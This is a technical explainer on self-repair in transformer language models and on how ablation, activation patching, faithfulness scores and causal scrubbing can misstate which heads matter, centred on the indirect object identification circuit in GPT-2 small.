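# Self-repair and the reliability of ablation-based circuit claims in language models

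## What is self-repair, and why do direct and total effects disagree?

Self-repair, also called backup behaviour or the Hydra effect, occurs when a researcher disables one part of a neural language model and later parts change their output to partly compensate. It matters mainly to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal parts of a trained model produce a given behaviour. Researchers in that field often test a part by switching it off and measuring how much worse the model does. If other parts compensate, the test underestimates how much the disabled part normally contributes, and a part that contributes most of a behaviour can look unnecessary.

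### The model, the task and the circuit

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as the possible next token. For each token position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read this vector and add their output to it. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the last word can copy information from an earlier name. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks) work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Because components only add to the stream, the final vector before rescaling is the sum of their outputs.

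Most of what researchers know about self-repair goes back to one task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the correct name, here "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

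They were looking for the circuit behind this behaviour, the subset of components and connections that produces it. The circuit they found has 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice. Another group, the S-inhibition heads, carries that signal to the end of the sentence and steers attention away from "John". Three name mover heads, labelled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and head number, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two more heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

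Ablation switches a head off by replacing its output with a value meant to carry no relevant information. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names, which keeps the grammatical information but removes the information about which name is repeated.

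### Three heads removed, five per cent lost

The team found the name movers with path patching, a technique it introduced to isolate a head's influence on the output from the effects of other heads. It ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with three random names, and stored every head's output from both runs. It then reran the IOI sentence, replacing one head's output with its random-name value and holding every other head at its original output. The change could reach the logits only along the residual stream and through MLPs, so the drop in logit difference measured how much the head contributed by those routes.

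Most roles in the circuit had several heads, so the researchers knocked out all three name movers together to check for any they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

They ran path patching again on the damaged model and found that heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. They kept eight of these, using a 2% threshold they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mostly follow the repeated name. The negative name movers also suppressed the correct answer less, and head 10.7 even began to promote it. So even in the original experiment, the recovery came from both more support by some heads and less opposition by others.

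Despite their name, backup heads probably do more than fill in for ablated name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that these heads can move names in more general text with nothing ablated. They also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to move names. Both kinds of head seem to respond to the same cue, and on IOI the name movers, which come earlier, usually respond first.

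### Two ways to measure a head

Since the final vector is a sum, the logit of any token is also very nearly a sum, with one term for each component, provided that LayerNorm's scale stays fixed at its value from the ordinary run. A head's term in that sum is its direct effect: how far its own output pushes up the logit of the correct token. Nobody has to ablate anything to compute it. (Path patching uses a slightly wider notion of "direct", since it lets MLPs respond to the change.)

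The total effect comes from an ablation. The researcher replaces the head's output, lets everything after it recompute, and records the change in the logit. If no later component depended on the head, the two numbers would match. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between them:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose ablating a head removes its entire direct effect of 0.5, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later components restored 0.3 of the 0.5 lost.

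Rearranging the formula shows that an ablation score is the sum of the head's lost contribution and any change in what later components contribute. A drop of 0.2 could therefore come from a head that contributed 0.2 with no response from later components, or from a head that contributed 2.0, of which later components restored 1.8. If later components needed the head's output as an input, they do worse without it, and the total effect is larger than the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and distinguish it from self-repair.

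Self-repair can also occur without another component taking over the removed one's role. In one of their examples, an early component adds some amount x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the early component also removes that response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and by the formula self-repair is 0.7x. They call this anti-erasure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that compensation in general is opposition that was already present before the ablation.

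### The name movers measured again

Gong, Lu and colleagues analyzed the IOI case in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), a paper mainly about a search method for backup heads. They summed each group of heads' direct contributions to the logit difference before and after setting the three name movers' outputs to zero. The "everything else" row below is the total minus the heads' contributions.

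| Part of the model | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.567 | +1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | +0.392 | +1.165 |
| Everything else | +0.261 | +0.218 | −0.043 |
| Logit difference | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The name movers directly contributed almost all of the model's margin, but removing them reduced the margin by only about a ninth of that contribution. The margin recovered the rest, about 2.2 logits. The eight documented backups supplied just under half of this recovery, and the 133 heads without that label supplied slightly more. The net contribution of those 133 heads changed from opposing the correct answer in the intact model to supporting it after the ablation. They include the negative name movers, which fits what the 2022 experiment found.

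The starting value of 2.57 is not directly comparable with the original study's 3.56. Gong and colleagues used one sentence template, with 96 prompts for each of four random seeds, and ablated with zeros. The original 2022 study used 15 templates and ablated with averages. Because the prompts and ablations differed, the gap between Gong and colleagues' 11% fall and the original 5% fall is not evidence that repair is weaker than first thought.

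A rise in the backups' contribution does not prove that the model relies on it. To test that, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, which kept their ordinary contribution but stopped them from responding to the removal. The logit difference dropped by a further 0.57, with a spread of 0.09 across seeds, so the model does rely on the backups' response.

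But the loss of 0.57 from freezing the backups is only half of 1.11, the amount by which their direct contribution rose. Direct and total effects disagree again, this time for the backups. The rise of 1.11 is a change in direct effect and counts only what the backups write, while the loss of 0.57 is a total effect. Once the backups are frozen, everything after them recomputes, and other components can compensate for the missing response. The backups are in the last three layers, but most of them still have heads and MLPs downstream. LayerNorm probably adds to the gap too, because each direct contribution uses the scale from its own run, so a frozen head's contribution can change while its output stays the same. The published figures do not separate these causes.

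Gong and colleagues warn against reading a freezing loss as a share of the total repair. In one of their comparisons, freezing a different set of eight heads, picked because their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, produced a loss of 1.97. Only three of those eight were documented backups. A freezing test shows that a set of heads matters once the name movers are gone, but not what fraction of the repair they account for.

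The dependence is clearer when heads are ablated in groups. Removing the three name movers lowers the margin by 0.28, and removing only the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, although the effects of ablating them one at a time add up to only 0.67. Ablating either group alone therefore understates its importance, because the other group compensates. About half of the original margin remains after all eleven are removed, so the model has other ways of finding the name.

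### Beyond one circuit

The 2022 team suspected that the effect came from dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes parts of a network and so trains it to work with parts missing. They asked whether the effect would appear elsewhere, and within a year it appeared in a model trained without dropout.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They ablated whole attention layers and MLP layers rather than single heads, using replacement values from 15 other prompts (resample ablation). For every layer, they compared its direct effect on the model's top token with the total effect of removing it.

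The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes a layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. On most prompts and in most layers, it was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 sharply increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top token's logit, reduced it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation, and nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs reducing the logit less. The study established that dropout is not necessary for self-repair. However, it ablated whole layers, which is a crude intervention.

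Rushing and Nanda therefore studied single heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B, an openly released model, on a million tokens of its training data, and they repeated the measurement in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, so that they measured it when it was active. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, which was partial on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head. For some heads with a large direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. Earlier-stage heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to be repaired at all, though this was an informal observation.

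Part of the effect turned out to be arithmetic. LayerNorm divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the vector shorter, the divisor shrinks from S to S′, and everything still in the stream counts for more. If nothing else responds,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

In an invented case, the logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Rescaling has offset more than half of the head's direct effect without any other head or MLP changing its output. On real text, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. That figure is a rough indication, because each token's share had to be capped between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. Most of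 the self-repair in the IOI circuit does not come from rescaling. When Gong and colleagues froze LayerNorm's scale, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effect.

These two studies established that self-repair is common, and the newest measurements suggest that its size depends heavily on the model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which also uses IOI, exactly decomposes the gap between direct and total effects into weaker subtraction by suppressing heads, the net response of all other components, and normalization. When ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL were zeroed, the network restored 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the other components, and the rest from normalization.

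They then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, at an equal direct loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model repaired slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model was still left with a loss of about 0.38 logits. The larger model had much less suppression to release, and its other heads also responded more weakly. A second model family showed the same trend. These results cover only one task, but they are a good reason not to assume that a repair rate measured in GPT-2 small applies to a bigger model.

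### What each measure can support

A direct effect measures how much a head contributed directly to the answer in one run of the intact model, not what the model would have done without that head. The name movers contributed 2.52 of a 2.57 margin, yet removing them reduced the margin only slightly. A large direct effect therefore doesn't prove that the model needs a head, and a head with a small direct effect may still be useful because some heads work entirely through others. The S-inhibition heads matter mostly because they steer the name movers' attention. Removing them reduced the margin by 1.31 logits in the 2026 experiments, more than four times the reduction from removing the name movers.

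A total effect measures what the model loses under a particular ablation, after everything downstream has adjusted. It reveals little about what the head was doing beforehand. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output is x plus a correction. In one version, the correction always cancels x, so x never influences the output. In the other, the correction is zero while x is intact and replaces x when it is missing, so x normally supplies the whole output. Ablating x changes nothing in either case, so a total effect near zero can't distinguish a head that never mattered from one that supplied the entire answer.

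Self-repair does limited damage to circuit research as long as it is partial. Rushing and Nanda argue that finding a circuit only requires telling important heads from unimportant ones, and that a few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when their scores are heavily reduced. They add that borderline heads may still be misclassified, and that repair can be close to complete on narrow tasks. IOI is such a task. Ablating each of the three name movers separately lowers the margin by about 4%, and the three reductions sum to 0.30 logits, although together these heads write nearly all of the margin.

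## Which patching choices change the answer when a model repairs itself?

An ablation score depends on the replacement value as well as on self-repair. If that value still carries the information the researcher meant to remove, the component looks unimportant even without self-repair. If the value disrupts later components, the loss is larger than the component's absence alone would cause. The results also depend on which run receives the patch and how the researcher scores the output, and on IOI these choices determine which heads the researcher finds.

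### What to put in a component's place

In an early version of their work on the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over IOI sentences. Ablating the heads that detect the repeated name then seemed to do little harm, a result that on its own could easily have been mistaken for self-repair. But every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average still indicated that a name was repeated, though not which one, and the ablation left much of those heads' function in place. For the published circuit, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

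*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation does damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one, or can conflict with the intact components' outputs and push later activations into states that never arose in training. Li and Janson argue that only deletion measures a component's importance.

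Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss between the model with the component fixed at a and the intact model

They find the optimal constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. Because it is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular one. They also prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the input, fixed or random, gives a lower average loss. Any extra damage that zero ablation does compared with optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

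They compared the methods on every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. The last column below gives the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each method, for the median component.

| Replacement value | What it removes | What it breaks or leaves in | Optimal loss as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component wrote | Breaks later components that rely on its usual average | 11% |
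| Mean over task inputs | Whatever varies between those inputs | Leaves in what they share; may match no real input | 33% |
| Mean over three-name sentences | Also the fact that a name repeats | May match no real input | 32% |
| Resampled from another task input | The link to the current input | Inserts details of the other input, such as a wrong name | 18% |
| Value on a matched prompt with new names | Only what differs between the two prompts | Leaves in what they share; needs hand-built pairs | 89% |
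| Optimal constant | All information about the current input | Can still mislead later components a little | 100% |

For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and even substituting the averages used for the published circuit did about three times as much. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the damage measured with these two methods is spoofing. The ratios compare changes in the model's predictions, so they do not translate directly into logit differences.

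Spoofing raises an ablation score and self-repair lowers it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Optimal ablation reduces only spoofing. It may even create the best conditions for self-repair, because gradient descent runs through the whole model and favors constants that lead later components to compensate. This suits Li and Janson's question of how well the model could perform without the component. By that standard, a head with a perfect backup is unimportant, whatever it does in the intact model.

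### Which prompt to corrupt, and what to score

Activation patching runs the model on one input while giving a chosen component the value it took on another. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the result depends on how the input is corrupted. They ran GPT-2 small on corrupted versions of 500 IOI sentences, restored one head's output from the clean run, and measured how far this recovered the correct answer. They corrupted the second mention of the repeated name by either adding Gaussian noise to its input embedding or replacing it with the other name in the sentence. Replacement keeps the sentence natural and reverses the correct answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's.

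| Corruption and metric | Name movers (3) | Negative name movers (2) | S-inhibition (4) | Duplicate token (2) | Induction (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, probability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Replacement, logit difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The duplicate token and induction heads both help detect the repeated name. No combination found more than one name mover, although the name movers write nearly all of the answer. Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that a patch reveals only the components that handle whatever differs between the two prompts, and it does not involve self-repair. They repeated the experiment, corrupting the two names in the opening clause and leaving the second mention unchanged. Using logit difference, they then detected all three name movers and both negative name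 movers with either corruption method, but no S-inhibition heads. They recommend trying several choices of which tokens to corrupt.

They also recommend replacing tokens rather than adding noise, because noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training. In clean runs, the name movers' average attention to the correct name was 0.58. After noise, their attention to the two names was 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after token replacement but only about half of it after noise. When noise was used with probability as the metric, head 0.10 appeared harmful, although it helps detect the repeated name.

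They prefer logit difference to probability as the metric because a probability cannot fall below zero. After token replacement, the correct name's probability was only 0.03, so restoring a head that opposes the answer could lower it by at most that much. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected because the detection threshold was a drop of about 0.027. This is a serious gap for research on self-repair, since the model recovers partly because the negative name movers oppose the answer less.

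### Noising and denoising

All of these experiments use denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two methods are not symmetric. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behavior, and denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it.

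Logic gates illustrate the difference between noising and denoising. If the answer requires both A and B, as when a later head relies on an earlier one, noising either one breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, noising A alone doesn't change the answer, because B still works, while denoising either one restores it. Noising is therefore better for finding components that depend on each other, and denoising is better for finding components that can substitute for each other.

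Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as the second kind of gate, but warn that these heads don't fit well into the usual definition of a circuit. They add that backups usually make up for only part of the loss, so the original component remains visible, though the name movers are nearly an exception.

The gate description also holds only if both components are active in the clean run, and a backup may not be. Let c be 1 if the prompt contains the cue for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Head A writes a = c. Head B responds to the same cue only when A writes 0, so it writes b = c × (1 − a). The model answers correctly when a + b = 1. In the clean run, A writes 1 and B writes 0, and in the corrupted run both write 0. The table compares this pair with two heads that always respond to the cue, either of which is enough for a correct answer.

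| Patch | B works only when A is silent | Both heads always on |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | Right | Right |
| Noise B | Right | Right |
| Noise both | Wrong | Wrong |
| Denoise A | Right | Right |
| Denoise B | Wrong | Right |

Noising one head at a time finds nothing in either case. Denoising finds both always-on heads but misses the idle backup, B, because B's clean value is zero. The researcher has to remove A first to see what B can do. The eight backups in GPT-2 small fall between these two cases, since as a group they already contribute a little in the intact model.

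### How far the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn the difference between noising and denoising into a quantity. They borrow their terms from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes by which it travels. Write Y for the model's score, such as the logit difference. The noising effect is the natural indirect effect (NIE), the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE), and the difference between them is the interaction (INT):

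NIE = Y(clean) − Y(clean, head corrupted)

PIE = Y(corrupted, head clean) − Y(corrupted)

INT = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, head clean) − Y(clean, head corrupted) + Y(corrupted)

Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction measures how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the toy case with the idle backup, noising A has an effect of 0 and denoising it has an effect of 1, so A's interaction is −1. For B, all three quantities are 0.

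The paper proves that the interaction is limited by how far the change of prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the head, and how sharply the later computation curves between those states. Very similar prompts should therefore give similar results in both directions. The paper tests this by ranking all of GPT-2 small's heads by each measure and computing the rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. The correlation was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task in which only one word changes between singular and plural. On IOI, it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used three random names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with random names was 0.15.

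Choosing similar prompts so that noising and denoising agree can hide important heads, however. With swapped names, noising ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit, even though one of them, head 5.5, ranked second with random names. Agreement between noising and denoising is therefore not evidence that either has found every important head.

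With random names, noising and denoising each missed a different part of the circuit. Name mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.58 logits, but its interaction of −2.28 left a noising effect of only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4 and 12 under denoising but between 15 and 128 under noising. Denoising missed most of the heads that prepare the signal about the repeated name. Noising ranked all nine of them in the top 26, while denoising kept only head 5.5 there, because it restores each head in a prompt that has no repeated name for the signal to act on.

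A negative interaction does not show which other component provides the backup. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have negative interactions, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising them did about the same damage whether or not the name movers were present. Head 10.2 is closer to the idle backup in the toy case. Its interaction is only −0.07, but its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Head 11.2 went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. These are total effects, whereas the 2022 team chose its backups by direct effects, so the three unresponsive heads may still contribute more directly to the answer after the ablation. But the label "backup name mover" covers heads that behave differently.

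### Does ablation switch the backups on?

The toy case doesn't specify what happens if head A is only weakened. With A at half strength, a backup that responds in proportion would already write half the answer, while one that switches on only after a failure would still write nothing. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these two kinds of backup because it tests only one setting of A.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They took pairs of prompts with opposite answers and recorded an important component's value on each. If m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the clean one, then setting the component to v gives a dose of

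λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the clean value in place, 0 puts the component at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite prompt. Any ablation is equivalent to some dose, but not one that the researcher chose. Suppose a component has the value 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the opposite prompt. The midpoint is 2 and Δ is −2, so setting the component to zero gives a dose of −2. Zero ablation therefore pushes the component well past its value on the opposite prompt, rather than just removing the signal.

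Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the two answers are equally common, but the dose can be extreme for a pair whose two values are close together. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for mean ablation on IOI and found a median close to 0 for name movers 9.6 and 9.9, but 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9 fell outside the range from −1 to +1. With resampling from a balanced set of prompts, the replacement is roughly equally likely to resemble the clean value or to support the opposite answer. Some of the variation between ablation studies may therefore reflect different doses.

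Their main experiment asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. The team varied the dose on those neurons and measured the contribution E of later units, meaning single neurons or directions in the weights. They fitted a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not change with the dose, and the slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the altered neurons. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the original signal weakens, which looks like self-repair. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the contributions at +½ and −½, depending on the model.

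The authors conclude that these units oppose the main signal all along and that ablation merely releases the opposition. The smooth response is evidence against a switch that turns on after damage, at least for these units, but it does not establish that the response is exactly linear. A curve through the same three doses predicted the intermediate ones better than a straight line did, though the bend was small, and beyond −1 the response leveled off. The authors also picked the units for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion that fit the line may not hold for units in general.

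IOI offers a better test of whether the result generalizes, because other researchers had chosen the heads. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and examined ten heads in the next two layers. Seven fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. Among the backups that Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured, 11.2 and 10.2 responded most in both studies and 10.1 hardly responded in either. This agreement is useful because the two methods are quite different. But the test covers only ten heads in one small model, and the results are somewhat fragile. When the clean run was left out of the fit, two of the seven heads no longer qualified, and a head that the intervention cannot reach did qualify. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not rule out components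 that activate only under ablation.

The newer study's broader claim, that self-repair has a single explanation, conflicts with Rushing and Nanda's view that it has several causes, including LayerNorm rescaling. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The newer study found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution, based on one example neuron in each of three models. These percentages measure different things, and the interventions also differ. Deleting a component tends to shorten the final vector, whereas swapping in a value from the opposite prompt can lengthen it.

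Ahmad and colleagues make this point themselves and say that studies using deletion still need to control for rescaling. This weakens the claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Opposition that was already present may account for much of how later heads and neurons respond, but rescaling is a separate cause of self-repair when a researcher deletes a component.

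## Do high faithfulness scores show that a circuit is complete?

A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is complete. To measure faithfulness, researchers keep the circuit, ablate the rest of the model and check how well the circuit does the task alone. The primary heads keep running, so a backup that activates only when they are removed stays inactive, and ablating it doesn't lower the score. A circuit that omits its backups can therefore get a perfect score. If researchers then remove that circuit from the full model, the backups activate, and performance drops much less than one would expect from the score.

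### Three criteria for a circuit

After finding the backup heads, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. For any part X of the model, F(X) is the average logit difference when everything outside X is ablated. C \ K and M \ K are the circuit and the full model without the heads in a set K.

Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

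Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.

Minimality requires that, for every head v in the circuit, there is a set K of other circuit heads for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

In the earlier toy model, head A supplies the answer, and head B supplies it only when A does not. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and the proposed circuit contains only A. The circuit and the full model both score 1, so the faithfulness gap is 0. If K is A, removing K from both leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the full model still has B and scores 1. The incompleteness score is therefore 1, the largest possible value. A common test of whether a circuit is necessary removes the whole circuit from the model, which is the completeness test with K equal to C.

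The minimality test is meant to keep irrelevant heads out of a circuit. It allows backup heads to pass because each head can be tested after a set of other heads, K, has been removed. If head B backs up head A, removing B changes nothing until A is gone, so K has to include A. Wang and colleagues tested most of their backups this way. With the three name movers already gone, removing backup 10.10 cut the circuit's score from 2.11 to 1.88. Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference for some choice of K. However, the test counts only the size of the change, not its direction. After name movers 9.9 and 10.0 were removed, removing the third, 9.6, raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11, and this increase counted as evidence that 9.6 belongs in the circuit.

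### How the IOI circuit scored

The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. Completeness was harder to check because the circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets. Wang and colleagues tested ten random sets and each class of heads, such as all the name movers. The incompleteness scores were small in both cases.

They then searched for sets of heads with high incompleteness scores, building each set one head at a time and choosing each head from ten random candidates. The highest score they found was 3.09. Removing those few heads from both the circuit and the full model left a gap between their logit differences equal to 87% of the model's original logit difference. Because the search was greedy and covered few sets, worse ones may exist.

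Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of these sets, which mix heads from several classes. Each of the four they list includes at least one induction head and one head that attends to the previous token. Both kinds help detect the repeated name, so the missing components probably aren't limited to heads that copy names. We also can't tell from the score whether those components were idle or had been active all along.

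"Interpretability in the Wild" provides the clearest evidence against relying on faithfulness by comparing its full circuit with a naive one. The naive circuit was half the size because it had no backups or negative name movers and left out some of the heads that detect the repeated name. Yet its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. This may partly be because leaving out the backups lowers the score, while leaving out the negative name movers raises it. Tests that knocked out random sets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. But the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits, so passing the easier tests is weak evidence of completeness.

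### Causal scrubbing

A stricter test checks which information travels along which route, as well as which heads are present. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization where most of the IOI work took place, introduced such a test. It works as follows:

1. The researcher draws a diagram of what the model supposedly computes and matches each step to a part of the model.
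2. The researcher picks a random reference input and starts at the model's output.
3. For each relevant part feeding into the output, the researcher draws another input that agrees with the reference on the feature the part supposedly computes. The part must then work from that new input.
4. For everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, the researcher substitutes activations from an unrestricted random input.
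5. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for each relevant part, using its newly drawn input as the reference, until reaching the start of the model. The final score is an average over many reference inputs.

Suppose a model checks whether either of the first two numbers in a list is greater than 3, and the hypothesis is that part A checks the first number. The lists (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so replacing A's activation on one list with its activation on the other should not hurt performance. If performance falls after the swap, A was carrying other information that mattered. A hypothesis with many steps can require dozens of swaps at once. In one of its tests, Redwood combined up to 51 inputs in a single run of a small model that checks whether parentheses balance.

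Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI study, applied a simple version to the study's circuit. Paths in the circuit received the correct sentence, while all other paths received a sentence from the same template with random names. He first allowed every MLP on the circuit's paths, since the original study had not examined MLPs, and the circuit recovered 50% of the logit difference. It recovered 22% under a stricter hypothesis, which allowed only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit and limited where the name movers could get their information.

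Across 100 samples, the standard deviations were 57 and 64 percentage points, larger than the averages. The standard errors are only about 6 points, so the averages are still informative, but the circuit's performance on any single sentence could be far from the average.

Variengien gave two reasons for the gap between these results and the original 87%. He thought resampling was more destructive here than averaging, which fits Li and Janson's later finding that resampling did more excess damage to a typical component on this task. He also pointed out that causal scrubbing selects paths, while the faithfulness test selected whole heads. In the faithfulness test, a name mover could therefore still read an induction head's correct output directly, through a connection that the circuit doesn't include and that causal scrubbing blocks.

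He concluded that the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other paths matter too. The results lowered his opinion of the explanation but did not make him strongly question the paper's claims.

Attributing the shortfall to self-repair would be a mistake, because the test does not separate the effect of missing paths from the harm done by resampled values, and the circuit already included the eight known backups. Causal scrubbing can also miss an idle backup. In the toy model, replacing B's output with its value from another prompt changes nothing while A is working, so a hypothesis that omits B passes perfectly.

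Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can accept incomplete hypotheses, giving the negative name movers as an example. A hypothesis that ignores them can overstate how much the other heads contribute, which hides other omissions. One of the method's developers later commented that he no longer knew how to interpret scores such as 20% or 50%. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but he could not say how useful a partly correct one was.

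### How much the test itself changes the score

The original 87% also depends on how the circuit was tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same IOI circuit with different methods. Whether they ablated heads or connections mattered most. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of connections between particular heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, which left connections outside the circuit intact among the heads they kept.

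| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher; well over 100% at the specified token positions |
| Resample from three-name sentences instead of averaging | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
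| Use only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
| Average each sentence's percentage instead of using average logit differences | Higher |

A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit favors the correct name more strongly than the full model does. The aim is to match the model, so a score above 100% does not indicate an especially good circuit. Miller and colleagues were concerned that the score was so high when connections were ablated at specific token positions, since this version was closest to the original hypothesis. The result also complicates Variengien's second explanation. He suggested that selecting paths had lowered the score, but here moving from heads to connections raised it. However, the two tests differ in other ways, including that causal scrubbing controls whole chains of connections.

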